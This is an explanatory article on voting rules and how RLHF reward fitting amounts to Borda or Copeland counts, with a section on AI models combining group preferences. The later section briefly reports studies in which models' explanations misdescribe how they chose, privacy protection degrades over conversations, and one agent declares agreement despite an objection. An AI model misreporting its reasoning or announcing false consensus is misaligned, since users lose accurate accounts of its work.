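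For Borda and Copeland, distortion is at most 2.2 when β is 1 and 5.1 when β is 5, however many options there are. Noise helps because voters randomly order options they value equally. This prevents an option that is worthless to everyone from repeatedly ranking second, as one does in the three-ballot Borda example. Plurality does not benefit in the same way, because similar options still split first-place votes. Its distortion is at least about 49 with 100 options and a β of 5.

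But this is a weak argument against plurality when there are few options. For four options, plurality's lower bound is 1, the lowest possible distortion. When β is 5, the bound exceeds the limit for Borda and Copeland only if there are at least 13 options. The noisy bounds also assume a very large electorate, but only 13 colleagues are voting here. Alipour and Goyal note that the ranking of the rules changes again if satisfaction depends on how close an option is to the voter on a map of opinion. Copeland then has a much lower distortion than Borda.

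All these figures are based on the assumption that one person's satisfaction can offset another's. Dowding adapts an example from Mackie in which five business school staff and four teetotal theologians choose one drink for a reception. The list has six drinks, and the business school staff rank beer first while the theologians rank it last. Coffee wins the Borda count by 40 points to beer's 25. If the list also includes wine, gin, whisky and vodka, which the theologians rank below beer, beer beats coffee by 61 to 56. The theologians object to beer as strongly as before, but their objection now has less weight in the count. Dowding concludes that no count of rankings can protect such an objection, and that the liberal solution is to give the theologians a special right.

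### If the group agreed on the rule beforehand

Under a procedural standard, the winner has authority because the members agreed to the rule before they knew what it would pick, not because the winner is the best option. If the colleagues had adopted Copeland last year, D would be their choice this year, even though Borda would have picked C. Mackie reports a similar point from Coleman and Ferejohn, that where a question has no correct answer, the group mainly needs to have agreed on some convention.

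Ingham argues that people who vote directly on policies control them in a plain sense, even if majorities form a cycle, because the result depends on what they do and any majority can block a proposal. This largely answers Riker, because it doesn't require a popular will.

Agreeing on a rule in advance is not enough to make it fair. Ingham imagines a rule that keeps an incumbent in office unless a challenger wins a majority and a hundred dice all come up six. Voters can technically remove the incumbent, which is all that Riker requires of a democracy, but they have no real control. A fair procedure also has to respond to the ballots and give people equal influence. It helps if nobody can predict whom the rule will favor, because a majority that knows it will always win could agree to a rule in advance and still treat the minority unfairly.

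The procedural standard doesn't determine a venue for the 13 colleagues, because they never agreed on a rule. If they now voted on which rule to use, they would in effect be voting on the venue. A's six supporters would choose plurality, B's four instant-runoff and C's three the Borda count. Nobody would choose Copeland, which elects D, although a majority prefers D to each of the other venues.

### Which standard fits which decision

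The winner should be judged by whether it is correct when voters share a goal and later events could show who was right, as when engineers rank the possible causes of a fault. Past cases can show how accurate the voters are. The best guess is the Borda winner if they are only slightly better than chance, and a Condorcet winner if they are usually right.

Satisfaction is a suitable standard for a one-time choice when people have different tastes and must live with the result, such as where to hold a yearly meeting. If possible, the group should ask how strongly people feel. It should also settle some objections before the vote, such as by excluding a venue that a colleague who uses a wheelchair can't enter, however well that venue would do under any of the rules.

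Procedure matters most when the losers have to accept the result and there will be further votes, as when a committee elects its chair. Members may never agree on who would make the best chair, but they can check that the count followed the rule.

Many decisions mix these standards. A venue's capacity is a question of fact, while whether the venue is worth a long train ride is a matter of taste. The colleagues could check the capacities first and then rank only the venues that are large enough.

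## The voting rules that AI training on human feedback applies

People who judge an AI model's responses may not know that they are voting, but the company that trains the model combines their judgments, and when people disagree, it has to favor some judgments over others. Under ideal conditions, the most common training method ranks responses by Borda count. If the company makes a small change in how it prepares the data, the method ranks them by Copeland's rule instead.

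### From comparisons to behavior

This method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It has four steps:

1. A language model writes two or more responses to the same prompt.
2. People called labelers say which of two responses is better, or rank several, which the company then splits into pairs.
3. The company fits a reward model, which gives every response a score, so that the responses people preferred tend to score higher.
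4. The company trains the language model to produce high-scoring responses, with a penalty for moving too far from its earlier behavior.

The third step usually uses the Bradley-Terry model of paired comparisons. If r(x) is the reward of response x, the model assumes that a labeler prefers x to y with probability σ(r(x) − r(y)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)). This probability is 50% when the rewards are equal and about 73% when x's reward is higher by 1. Fitting the model means finding the rewards that make the labelers' actual choices most probable.

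Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) survey the research on this step in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*. They point out that it treats labelers as interchangeable and their disagreements as noise around a shared opinion. If labelers really want different things, fitting the reward model also determines how much each labeler's preferences count.

### Why the rewards follow the Borda count

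Suppose that n people have compared every pair of responses to one prompt, and that each response can receive any reward. As before, N(x, y) is the number who prefer x to y. The Bradley-Terry fit minimizes this loss:

L(r) = − the sum of N(x, y) × log σ(r(x) − r(y)) over all ordered pairs of different responses

Changing r(x) affects only the pairs that include x. The slope of the loss with respect to r(x) is the sum, over every other response y, of

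n × σ(r(x) − r(y)) − N(x, y)

The first term is the number of votes the model predicts for x against y, and the second is the actual number. At the minimum the slope is zero, so the predicted votes for x add up to the actual votes. The actual votes for x across all its pairwise contests are its Borda score:

Borda(x) = n × the sum of σ(r(x) − r(y)) over every other response y

We still need to show that a higher Borda score means a higher reward. Adding n/2 to both sides supplies the missing comparison of x with itself, because σ(0) = 1/2. The right-hand side is then f(r(x)), where f(t) is n times the sum of σ(t − r(z)) over all responses z. Since f is the same for every response and strictly increases with t, x has a higher Borda score than y exactly when it has a higher reward.

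The proof requires the loss to have a minimum at finite rewards, which it does if every pair has some votes on each side. It holds even if the labelers don't behave as the Bradley-Terry model assumes.

Halpern and colleagues trace the equation for the minimum to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 paper on scoring tournaments. Bradley and Terry, and later Ford, rediscovered it in the 1950s. Anderson and colleagues stated the link to Borda in nearly its present form in 2009, and Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell restated it for RLHF in *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023).

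The four venues can serve as responses to the prompt "Where should we meet?", with the 13 colleagues as labelers who each compare all six pairs. Fitting the model with the average reward set to zero gives C 0.19, D 0.12, A −0.12 and B −0.19, which is the Borda order. The fitted model predicts that 52% of people prefer C to D, although only six of the 13 do. This error occurs because C has only one reward for all its comparisons, so its 9 to 4 win over B also raises its predicted share against D.

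### How the ranking affects what the model writes

In the fourth step, the company maximizes the average reward minus a penalty for drifting from the starting model. If training reaches the best possible result, the new probability of a response is proportional to its old probability times e^(βr), where a larger β means a weaker penalty. Suppose the starting model recommends each venue a quarter of the time:

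| β | C | D | A | B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 30% | 28% | 22% | 20% |
| 10 | 66% | 30% | 3% | 1% |

C leads D by only one Borda point out of 78, but at β = 10 the model recommends C more than twice as often as D. Small differences in reward can therefore have large effects when training optimizes strongly for reward.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Aggregation*, a Stanford textbook chapter, derives the same link to Borda for DPO.

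In both cases, a response that many people find acceptable can beat one that a majority prefers. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) uses the same ballots as the earlier example, 3 ABC and 2 BCA, with blue, red and green in place of A, B and C. Training favors red even though three of the five people put blue first, which the paper calls counterintuitive.

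Avoiding responses that some users strongly dislike may well be desirable for a chatbot that serves many people. Halpern and colleagues also report the standard objection that this favors bland responses over distinctive ones that some people love and others hate.

### Majority labels and Copeland

Companies often collect several judgments on the same pair, keep only the majority's choice and discard the rest as noise. Halpern and colleagues say that many prominent systems do this. Keeping only the majority's choice replaces every N(x, y) with 1 if x won the contest against y and 0 if it lost. The proof works as before, except that the number of contests x won, which is its Copeland score, replaces the actual votes for x. Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) call this version Copeland RLHF in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*.

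There is one complication. D wins all three of its contests, so the fit can always improve by raising D's reward further, and no finite reward is best. In *Differential Voting* (2026), An, Nakshbandi and Du prove this for any single pair whose labels all agree. A penalty on large rewards solves the problem. If the loss includes half the sum of the squared rewards, the condition at the minimum becomes

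Copeland(x) = the sum of σ(r(x) − r(y)) over every other response y + r(x)

The right-hand side still increases with r(x), so the Copeland order holds. For the venues, the two ways of preparing the data give these rewards:

| Venue | Borda score | Reward from all comparisons | Contests won | Reward from majority labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 18 | −0.12 | 0 | −0.80 |
| B | 17 | −0.19 | 1 | −0.26 |
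| C | 22 | 0.19 | 2 | 0.26 |
| D | 21 | 0.12 | 3 | 0.80 |

The first pipeline favors C and the second favors D. Taking majority labels therefore changes which response the model learns to give here, even though an engineer might see it as routine data cleaning.

Xiao and colleagues argue that ordinary RLHF often amounts to Copeland. Paying two people to judge the same pair doubles the cost, so usually only one person labels each pair, and the label counts as a full win for one response and a loss for the other. A response that wins all its comparisons then gets the highest reward, and they offer this to explain why RLHF works well in practice.

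The theorem is correct, but it applies to the labels collected, which may not match what most people prefer. If a different random colleague judges each pair of venues, D wins all three of its comparisons only 16% of the time and C does so 17% of the time, although D is the Condorcet winner among the 13. A venue's average number of wins is its Borda score divided by 13, so C also wins more labels than D on average. A company that collects one label per pair and averages over many similar prompts therefore seems to get the Borda ranking. To get Copeland's ranking of the whole group, it needs enough labels on each pair to find the majority.

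### Near-duplicate responses

A language model often writes the same answer several times in slightly different words. The Borda count is sensitive to clones, and these paraphrases are close to being clones. In the earlier examples every ballot ranked the copy below the original, but labelers who compare two paraphrases are more likely to split evenly. The table shows what happens if three near-copies of one venue join the comparisons and people split evenly between a venue and its copies:

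| Venue copied | Borda score of C | Borda score of D | Highest reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 22 | 21 | C |
| A | 43 | 42 | C |
| B | 49 | 42 | C |
| C | 41.5 | 42 | D |
| D | 40 | 40.5 | D and its copies |

Copying C makes C lose, because D beats each copy by 7 to 6 while C only draws with its copies. Copying B helps C, which beats B by a wide margin. Nobody's opinion of the venues changes in any of these cases.

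Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang propose a fix in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025). They give each response a weight equal to the share of the space of possible responses that lies closer to it than to any other response in the set. Each comparison counts in proportion to the product of its two responses' weights. If D and its three copies share D's original weight, their combined effect on the rewards is about the same as D's alone, and C stays ahead.

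They prove that with this weighting and a penalty on large rewards, adding a copy of a response changes the other rewards by as little as desired if the copy is close enough. The proof assumes that people's preferences change smoothly between similar responses. Engineers no longer have to find and merge every duplicate, but they must decide how to measure similarity. A careless measure would treat two medical answers that differ only in the dose as near-duplicates.

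Majority labels also protect D in this example, since D or one of its copies beats every other venue however many copies there are.

### Uneven sampling and sparse data

The Borda result assumes that every pair appears equally often. In practice, a sampler draws the responses for comparison, so each response's score is its average result weighted by how often the sampler draws each opponent. C leads D only because of its large win over B, so D would have the highest reward if the sampler drew B less than half as often as each of the other venues.

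According to the Stanford chapter, labeling projects may include too many long or controversial responses, which changes the scores in the same way. If different groups of people judge different pairs, the scores also combine the votes of several electorates. The chapter adds that the link to Borda fails when people's choices don't fit the Bradley-Terry model, but the proof above doesn't assume they do.

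Even a perfect count includes only the people who took part. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that a reward model trained on an unrepresentative group of contractors combines the contractors' preferences rather than society's.

Sparse data add further error. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) bounds the error in estimated Borda scores. With many labelers, the bound shrinks roughly with the square root of their number, so halving it takes about four times as many. The bound is larger when the sampler rarely draws some responses. Most prompts get few comparisons, and the reward model must also score responses and prompts that no one has judged.

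### When everyone agrees and the reward model does not

A reward model has to score new responses, so it uses one set of parameters for all responses and can't give each one whatever reward fits best. Ge, Halpern and colleagues show in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) that this can violate even unanimity. They study linear reward models, which compute the reward as a weighted sum of numbers describing the response (its features). With Bradley-Terry and a wide range of other losses, the fitted model can give y a higher reward than x even when every labeler prefers x to y. None of the four voting rules elects y in such a case.

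Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, explain the failure with a single voter and three responses. In one version of their example, the features are (1, 0) for a, (0, 0) for b and (−0.1, 0.1) for c. The voter weights the features 0.5 and 1, so a is worth 0.5, b 0 and c 0.05. The squares of the fitted weights must add up to 1, and the best fit is about 1.00 and 0.06. With those weights, a is worth 1.00, b 0 and c −0.09, which wrongly ranks b above c.

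This happens because a is far from the other two responses, so separating a from both improves the fit most. The difference between b and c is small, so getting their order wrong worsens the fit only slightly. With several voters, the weights don't need an imposed limit, because large weights would worsen the fit wherever people disagree.

In the November 2026 version of their paper, Hollender and Kraiczy prove that unanimity can still fail with a more flexible reward model, whether it is a polynomial of any fixed degree or a neural network with suitably bounded parameters and one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two. For polynomials, two features and three voters are enough to produce a failure. For linear rewards, they recover unanimity under further assumptions by controlling the data so that the comparisons point equally in all directions and the two responses are always equally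 far apart. Even under these conditions, the learned reward can contradict majority preferences.

These theorems show that failures exist, but not how common they are. Large reward models also usually learn their features during training. Unanimity among many labelers is rare, but Hollender and Kraiczy are more concerned with training on a few written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, and treat each principle as a voter. Agreement among two or three principles is common, and a failure would then mean rewarding a response that is both less helpful and more toxic.

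*Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) measures how often a linear Bradley-Terry reward model reverses voters' shared preferences. The data come from the Habermas Machine, an AI system that drafts statements for groups discussing a public question. In each of 2,710 elections, five people ranked four statements. A model fitted to samples of 500 elections reversed 2.2% of the unanimous preferences and 22.7% of the other majority preferences. The second figure overstates the harm done by linearity, because Borda count itself sometimes goes against a majority.

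Their repair adds a separate correction to each response's linear reward, using the smallest corrections that satisfy every unanimous preference and as many majority preferences as cycles allow. These corrections don't help with new responses, so the method also penalizes the linear reward for each comparison it gets wrong. With this penalty, the linear reward alone reversed 0.4% of the unanimous preferences and 1.7% of the others.

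Ge and colleagues prove that with linear rewards, no method that uses only the winner of each pairwise contest can guarantee unanimity, so taking majority labels is not enough to restore it. Their alternative, leximax Copeland, builds a ranking from the top down. For each place, it picks the response with the highest Copeland score that a linear reward could put there without reversing a unanimous preference. This satisfies unanimity, as well as majority rule where there is no cycle, but it works only if some linear reward respects all the unanimous preferences. Nasipuri and colleagues' method has no such requirement, but it needs the corrections.

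### Losses matched to a voting rule

If the loss determines the voting rule, a company could choose the rule first and then look for a loss that produces it. An and colleagues do this for Kemeny's rule and for Copeland. Let d be the reward of the response a labeler preferred minus the reward of the other one. Their two losses for a single comparison are:

- **Soft Kemeny:** σ(−d/τ), which is near 0 if the rewards agree with the labeler and near 1 if they don't.
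- **Soft Copeland:** −tanh(k(σ(d/τ) − ½)) + λd²/2, which levels off once a response is clearly ahead, apart from a small penalty on large gaps.

The constants τ and k set how sharply each loss switches between right and wrong. As τ approaches zero, Soft Kemeny counts contradicted judgments, so its best ranking is Kemeny's (DCBA for the venues), or the closest to it that the reward model can represent. Training may be difficult, because the loss is almost flat whether the model is confidently right or confidently wrong.

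The case for Soft Copeland is weaker. The proof shows that the fitted gap for any single pair has the same sign as the majority's preference, but so does Bradley-Terry's. Over many pairs, if λ is very small, each pair contributes in proportion to its margin, and Kemeny's ranking again has the lowest total. If λ is very large, the rewards follow the Borda order. Neither rule is Copeland, although Kemeny and Copeland elect the same option whenever there is a Condorcet winner.

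That may be why Soft Copeland did well in the paper's tests, which used artificial preferences over five, seven or nine options and gave each option its own reward. Soft Copeland found the Copeland winner when there was a stable majority winner, while Bradley-Terry often missed the Condorcet winner when labelers came from groups with different tastes. An and colleagues did not train a language model with either loss.

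### Nash learning from human feedback

Any reward model puts responses in a single order, so it can't represent a majority cycle. Such cycles may be common when there are many responses. Xiao and colleagues cite a result from *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) that even with three labelers, the probability of a cycle approaches 1 as the number of responses grows. A Condorcet winner can still exist if the cycle is among responses it beats.

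In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), Munos, Valko and colleagues replace the reward model with a model that predicts which of two responses people prefer. They then treat training as a game between two language models, in which each writes a response and the one people are more likely to prefer wins. The goal is a language model that no other can beat more than half the time, which is a Nash equilibrium of the game. Their algorithm approaches this equilibrium by having the model compete against a mixture of its current and starting versions. They tested the algorithm on summarizing text.

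With a fixed set of responses and no penalty for drifting, the result is what voting theorists call a maximal lottery. If there is a Condorcet winner, the lottery always picks it, so the model would always recommend venue D. If there is a cycle, the lottery randomizes. In Condorcet's example with 60 voters, A beats B by 6 votes, B beats C by 24 and C beats A by 10. The lottery gives each option a probability proportional to the margin between the other two, which is 60% for A, 25% for B and 15% for C. Against this mixture, each option wins and loses by the same number of votes on average. B, for example, loses to A by 6 votes 60% of the time and beats C by 24 votes 15% of the time.

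The randomness settles cycles without an arbitrary tie-break, but it doesn't share influence between a majority and a minority. D's 7 to 6 wins are enough to exclude the other venues completely. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) aims instead for a model whose responses reflect each view in proportion to how many people hold it, so the model can't always follow the majority.

Nash learning has two theoretical advantages over Borda-based training. Gölz and colleagues prove that its worst-case distortion is about as low as any method can achieve from the same comparisons. *Regularization in the Axiomatic Approach to Learning from Human Preferences* finds that the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model improves the voting properties of Nash learning, whereas Borda-based training still fails key ones with it. Near-duplicates remain a problem because, although exact copies of a response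 don't affect a maximal lottery's choice among the other responses, Halpern and colleagues point out that copies with even tiny differences can.

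## Choosing and running a rule when an AI serves several people

An assistant that has just received 13 venue rankings, unlike a company preparing training data, has to combine them right away, and its users usually haven't said how.

### What models do when nobody names a rule

In *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?*, Du (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen 3.6 Plus on a small version of this problem. Two people rate five options, and one of them asks the model for a joint recommendation. Half of the 2,000 cases used random ratings from 0 to 10, and the other half used real ratings from pairs of people who had rated the same five films.

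Du compared the recommendations with two rules that use ratings, neither of which is among the four here. One picks the option with the highest total. The other picks the option whose lower rating is highest, which protects whoever likes the result less. One of the cases looks like this:

| | A | B | C | D | E |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The user who asks | 0 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| The other person | 4 | 2 | 9 | 4 | 2 |
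| Total | 4 | 6 | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| Minimum | 0 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 2 |

C has the highest total and D the highest minimum. By design, the two rules conflict in 1,200 of the 2,000 cases.

Each model received every case in three versions. In the first, the user said nothing about how to combine the ratings. In the second, the user kept that choice and told the model to ask if reasonable methods led to different results. In the third, the user let the model choose a method and asked for a brief explanation. These are the shares of conflict cases in which the model recommended a single option without asking:

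| Model | Nothing said | User keeps the choice | Model may choose |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 93.3% | 0.08% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 97.9% | 0% | 100% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 96.1% | 0% | 100% |

One instruction was therefore enough to make the models ask, which they rarely did without it. Even with the instruction, they still usually recommended an option when it was both people's favorite. GPT did so every time, Claude in 98.5% of cases and Qwen in 82.8%. When the two people had different favorites but both rules picked the same option, Claude made a recommendation in 65.3% of cases, Qwen in 20.3% and GPT in 1.0%. GPT's caution is defensible, since another reasonable rule might have picked a different option.

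Letting the model choose did not determine which option it would pick. The next table shows how often, in conflict cases, the models chose the option with the highest total. In nearly all the other conflict cases, they chose the option with the highest minimum.

| Model | Random ratings, nothing said | Random ratings, model may choose | Film ratings, nothing said | Film ratings, model may choose |
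| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.5% | 79.2% | 55.6% | 58.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 43.9% | 52.8% | 26.9% | 40.5% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 59.2% | 81.0% | 60.9% | 86.0% |

The models could apply either rule when Du named it, and they chose the right option in all 1,500 trials. When Du did not name a rule, the chosen option changed between two runs of the same prompt in 8.0% of cases for GPT, 10.0% for Qwen and 20.4% for Claude. A voting rule always gives the same result for the same ballots, so a model that isn't given a rule is not consistently applying one.

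The model's explanation may not reveal what it did either. *Consistent Explainers or Unreliable Narrators?* (2025) found that recommendations from four smaller models tended to match the highest total rating, while their explanations described averaging. The mismatch is harmless when everyone rates everything, because the same option then has the highest total and the highest average. Some explanations also cited how similar the users were or how diverse the list was, which is more worrying because neither calculation uses those things.

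Letting the user choose the method has a drawback too. When users kept that choice, the models nearly always listed the option each method would pick before asking which to use. In the example, the user who asks rates D at 4 and C at 1, so they have an obvious reason to prefer the method that picks D, and the other person has no say. An assistant that serves a group should ask everyone which method to use, preferably before it knows which option each method would pick.

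### A procedure for the group

A group can avoid most of these problems by giving its assistant a procedure:

1. Settle who may choose the rule.
2. Fix the rule and the tie-break before anyone, including the assistant, sees a ballot.
3. Close the list of options and merge near-copies.
4. Collect a complete ranking from each person in private.
5. Count the ballots with a program.
6. Report the winner, any other rule that would have changed it, and the reason.

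The person who writes to the assistant may not be the one entitled to choose the rule. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, argue that authority should come from an explicit policy, such as one based on ownership, delegation or consent, and that users should be able to contest the assistant's decisions. An assistant that defers to seniority could reinforce existing inequalities. For the yearly meeting, the organizer could propose Copeland in the invitation and give people a week to object.

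If the rankings are already in, the assistant can describe the rules without revealing which venue would win under each. This works only if people can't guess the winners. *Designing Rules to Pick a Rule* (Berker, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) cites research which found that voters often prefer whichever rule helps their candidate. Drawing lots among the rules would be even-handed, but for the 13 colleagues it would be a lottery over the four venues.

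The list of options needs the same care, because an AI can easily suggest three rooms in the same hotel. Merging them is worthwhile even under rules that resist clones, because those rules protect only against exact clones. A person should approve the merged list, because two rooms that look alike to a model may differ in a way that matters, such as lift access.

Private rankings prevent people from reacting to one another's ballots. *Fair Agents* (Forster, Müllner and colleagues, 2026) notes that how strategically AI agents vote may depend on whether they vote in turn or all at once, and on whether they can see the other votes. Its proposed system therefore hides each agent's preference model from the others. The paper also warns that when agents negotiate in ordinary language, those that speak first or argue most fluently can dominate. It proposes a design and does not test these claims,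 but keeping ballots private takes little effort.

The assistant also has to keep the ballots private. Yang and colleagues tested 26 models as assistants to several users with different permissions, and most got worse at protecting private information as conversations went on. Claude Sonnet 5's privacy score fell from 99.7 in the first round to 91.1 in the tenth. It is safer to store the ballots outside the conversation and give the assistant only the count.

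The assistant should not count until every ballot is in. In the meeting-scheduling test by Yang and colleagues, the best model, GLM-5.3, found a valid time in only 80.1% of cases. Some models settled on a time before asking everyone when they were free, and one declared agreement even though a participant had just objected. These tests covered schedules and explicit permissions, not the general problem of combining preferences, but declaring a result too early would also spoil a vote.

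Counting with a program also avoids the mistakes language models make when they apply a rule themselves. Waterschoot, Tintarev and Barile (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Growing Group Complexity*, told four small models which rule to apply to groups of two to eight people and lists of five to 50 items. The best model, Phi-4, was nearly perfect up to 80 ratings, but accuracy fell for all four models from 100 ratings on. With 400 ratings, Phi-4 was right 40% of the time when the prompt listed the ratings item by item, but only 16% when it listed them person by person, which is how ballots arrive. Adding three worked examples raised its accuracy on the longest lists from 57% to 85%.

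Newer models do better, but Du's perfect scores came from cases with only ten ratings each. A short program makes no such errors however many ratings there are, and anyone in the group can rerun it.

For the venues, the assistant could report that D won every head-to-head contest by one vote, and that Borda would have picked C because of its large win over B. It could add that plurality would have picked A and instant-runoff B, and that at least six people rank each of those venues last. The colleagues would then know how close the decision was, but it would stand because they agreed on Copeland beforehand.

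In very small groups, reporting the totals can reveal individual ballots. If only two people vote, each can subtract their own points from the Borda totals and work out the other's exact ranking. The assistant should announce only the winner in that case, unless both agree to share more.

### Groups of two or three

Assistants will often serve a couple, or three friends planning a trip. Suppose two people rank four options, one in the order W, X, Y, Z and the other in the order Z, X, Y, W. Plurality and instant-runoff produce a tie between W and Z, the two favorites. Borda picks X, with 4 points to 3 each for W and Z and 2 for Y. Copeland also picks X, which beats Y and ties with W and Z. X scores 2 points, W and Z score 1½ each, and Y scores 1.

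With two people, Borda and Copeland always agree. Each pairwise contest ends 2–0, 1–1 or 0–2, and Copeland awards 1, ½ or 0 points for these results, half of what Borda awards. Plurality and instant-runoff also agree with each other. If the two people share a favorite, it wins, and otherwise their two favorites tie.

With two voters, Borda and Copeland also protect each person from their last choice. The average Borda score with m options is m − 1, and an option that one person ranks last can score no more than that, even if the other ranks it first. It can therefore never win alone, and it can tie for first only if every option ties, which happens when the two rankings are exact opposites.

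With three people, plurality names a single winner only if at least two of them share a favorite. That option has a majority, so instant-runoff and Copeland elect it too. If all three have different favorites, plurality produces a tie, and the instant-runoff result depends on which favorite the tie-break removes first. Copeland can still pick a single winner unless the majority preferences form a cycle. On the ballots XYZ, YXZ and ZXY, for example, X beats each of the other options two to one.

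The following table gives the chance of a tie if all rankings are equally likely. For instant-runoff, a tie means the tie-break decides the winner.

| Group | Plurality and instant-runoff | Borda count | Copeland |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two people, three options | 2 in 3 | 1 in 3 | 1 in 3 |
| Two people, four options | 3 in 4 | 7 in 24 | 7 in 24 |
| Three people, three options | 2 in 9 | 5 in 36 | 1 in 18 |

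Real friends agree more often than this, but ties will still be common, so choosing a rule includes choosing how to break ties. A couple could take turns breaking them, which is fairer over time than using a fixed order of options.

The 1 in 18 for Copeland is the chance of a majority cycle. Borda also ties in a cycle, as well as on ballots such as XYZ, XYZ and YZX, where X and Y have 4 points each. With three people and three options, the four rules never name different single winners, and they disagree only when at least one of them ties.

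That changes with a fourth option. On two WXYZ ballots and one XYZW ballot, two people rank W first, so it wins under plurality, instant-runoff and Copeland, but Borda elects X by 7 points to 6. Before they rank anything, the three friends should decide whether two people's first choice should outweigh the third person's strong objection.

### Letting the data choose the rule

Instead of arguing about rules, a group could let its ballots decide. Berker and colleagues propose choosing the rule that would give the most similar result if the group voted again with different people. Since a group usually votes only once, they simulate a second vote:

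1. Split the voters into two groups at random.
2. Apply each candidate rule to both groups, which gives two rankings of the options per rule.
3. Count the pairs of options that the two rankings place in opposite orders. A pair that either ranking ties counts as half.
4. Repeat with many random splits, and choose the rule with the lowest average.

Suppose equal numbers of voters rank the options ABC, ACB and BCA, with at least two voters for each ranking. Berker and colleagues compare plurality with veto, under which the option with the fewest last places wins. Their method splits the voters into two halves and chooses the rule whose rankings for the two halves disagree least on average. Every option has the same number of last places overall, so if one half puts A last more often than B, the other half must do the opposite. Veto therefore gives the two halves reversed or tied orders, and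 averages at least 1.5 disagreements over the three pairs of options. Plurality averages at most about 1.3, because C has no first places and comes last in both halves of most splits. The method therefore chooses plurality, which seems right here, because of the two counts, only first places distinguish the options.

In simulations where voters estimated a true ranking, the most consistent rule was also the most accurate. Berker and colleagues then applied the method to 25 US city elections that had used instant-runoff. In 21 of them, at least one rule gave the same ranking in both halves of every split they tried, but which rule did so varied. Instant-runoff was sometimes the least consistent. But the test compares complete rankings, so a rule can do badly by reordering minor candidates even if it always elects the same winner.

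Choosing a rule this way keeps some guarantees. For example, if every candidate rule always elects the Condorcet winner, so does the combined procedure. But raising the winning option on some ballots can change which rule the method selects and so make that option lose, even if none of the candidate rules has this defect. Berker and colleagues found that such failures are rare.

For a group of 13, the method would mostly measure chance, because each half would have six or seven ballots, too few to show reliably whether a 7 to 6 majority for D over C would hold. Running the method on records of earlier votes and adopting the winning rule for the next decision would be more useful. This would also fix the rule before anyone sees the new ballots.

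In *Consensus vs. Dissent*, Waterschoot, Tintarev and Barile (2026) trained a language model on human judgments of earlier group recommendations. For each new group, the model predicted how fair, satisfying and agreeable people would find the result of each of six rules, and the system recommended the result with the best predictions.

The researchers then asked 284 people to judge recommendations for fictional groups of five choosing a restaurant. On a scale from −3 to 3, the model's choices averaged 0.82 for fairness, ahead of 0.61 for the next best method, in which members take turns choosing. The model's choices also came first for consensus, by 0.81 to 0.76, but second for satisfaction, by 0.68 to 0.70. Overall, the methods did not differ statistically significantly in perceived fairness, although the system clearly beat some fixed rules in groups with two opposed camps.

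The participants judged the groups from outside, so the study doesn't show whether real members would accept a result that went against them. Members might object that the system compares the outcomes before choosing a rule. A group that trusts the system can agree in advance to use it, but should then treat the system itself as the rule rather than as a neutral way to choose one.

### Finding a statement everyone can accept

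A group may want an AI to draft a shared statement instead of choosing from a fixed list. The Habermas Machine does this and selects among its drafts with Schulze's rule, which elects a Condorcet winner whenever one exists. Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, argue that such a rule suits this task poorly because a bare majority can override everyone else.

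The proportional veto core is a standard that gives each coalition of voters a veto in proportion to its size. A coalition with 30% of the voters can block a statement if its members all prefer the same alternatives to it and those alternatives make up more than 70% of the statements. The core consists of the statements that no coalition can block.

With 13 colleagues and four venues, any four people can block a venue they all rank last, because a group of four must prefer more than 9/13 (69%) of the venues to it, and they prefer 75%. Seven people rank A last and six rank B last, so both are blocked. Nobody ranks C or D last. Blocking either would require at least seven people who all prefer the same two venues to it, or ten who all prefer the same one, and neither group exists. The standard therefore leaves C and D, the same two that remained after the pairwise comparison.

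Chooi and colleagues define an option's shortfall as the largest amount by which any coalition exceeds the blocking threshold. The shortfall is 0 for C and D, about 0.29 for A (3/4 − 6/13), and about 0.21 for B (3/4 − 7/13).

To test voting rules, they had GPT-5 mini play 100 people with different backgrounds, write a statement for each and rank all 100 statements. They did this ten times for each of six political topics. Each rule saw only 20 of the people and 20 of the statements, and the researchers then measured its choice against the full set. Lower scores are better:

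| Method | Abortion | Average over six topics |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Veto by consumption | 0.0008 | 0.0005 |
| Borda count | 0.0075 | 0.0026 |
| Schulze | 0.0108 | 0.0047 |
| Instant-runoff | 0.0203 | 0.0128 |
| Random statement | 0.0609 | 0.0180 |
| Plurality | 0.0865 | 0.0337 |

Plurality did worse than a random choice on every topic. With 20 voters and 20 statements, a statement can win with only a few first-place votes, no matter how many other voters dislike it. The five voting rules ranked in the same order on real election data from PrefLib.

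The top-scoring rules differ only slightly. One person is 0.01 of the simulated population, so the average difference between Borda and Schulze is about a fifth of a person. The test did not include Copeland, but Copeland and Schulze elect the same option whenever there is a Condorcet winner, so their scores would probably have been close.

Veto by consumption, the method that did best, always picks from the veto core of the ballots it is given. Everyone strikes out their least favorite remaining option at the same speed, moving to their next least favorite when it is gone, and the last option left wins. On the venue ballots, A is eliminated first because seven people are striking it out. B is eliminated next, then C, so D wins.

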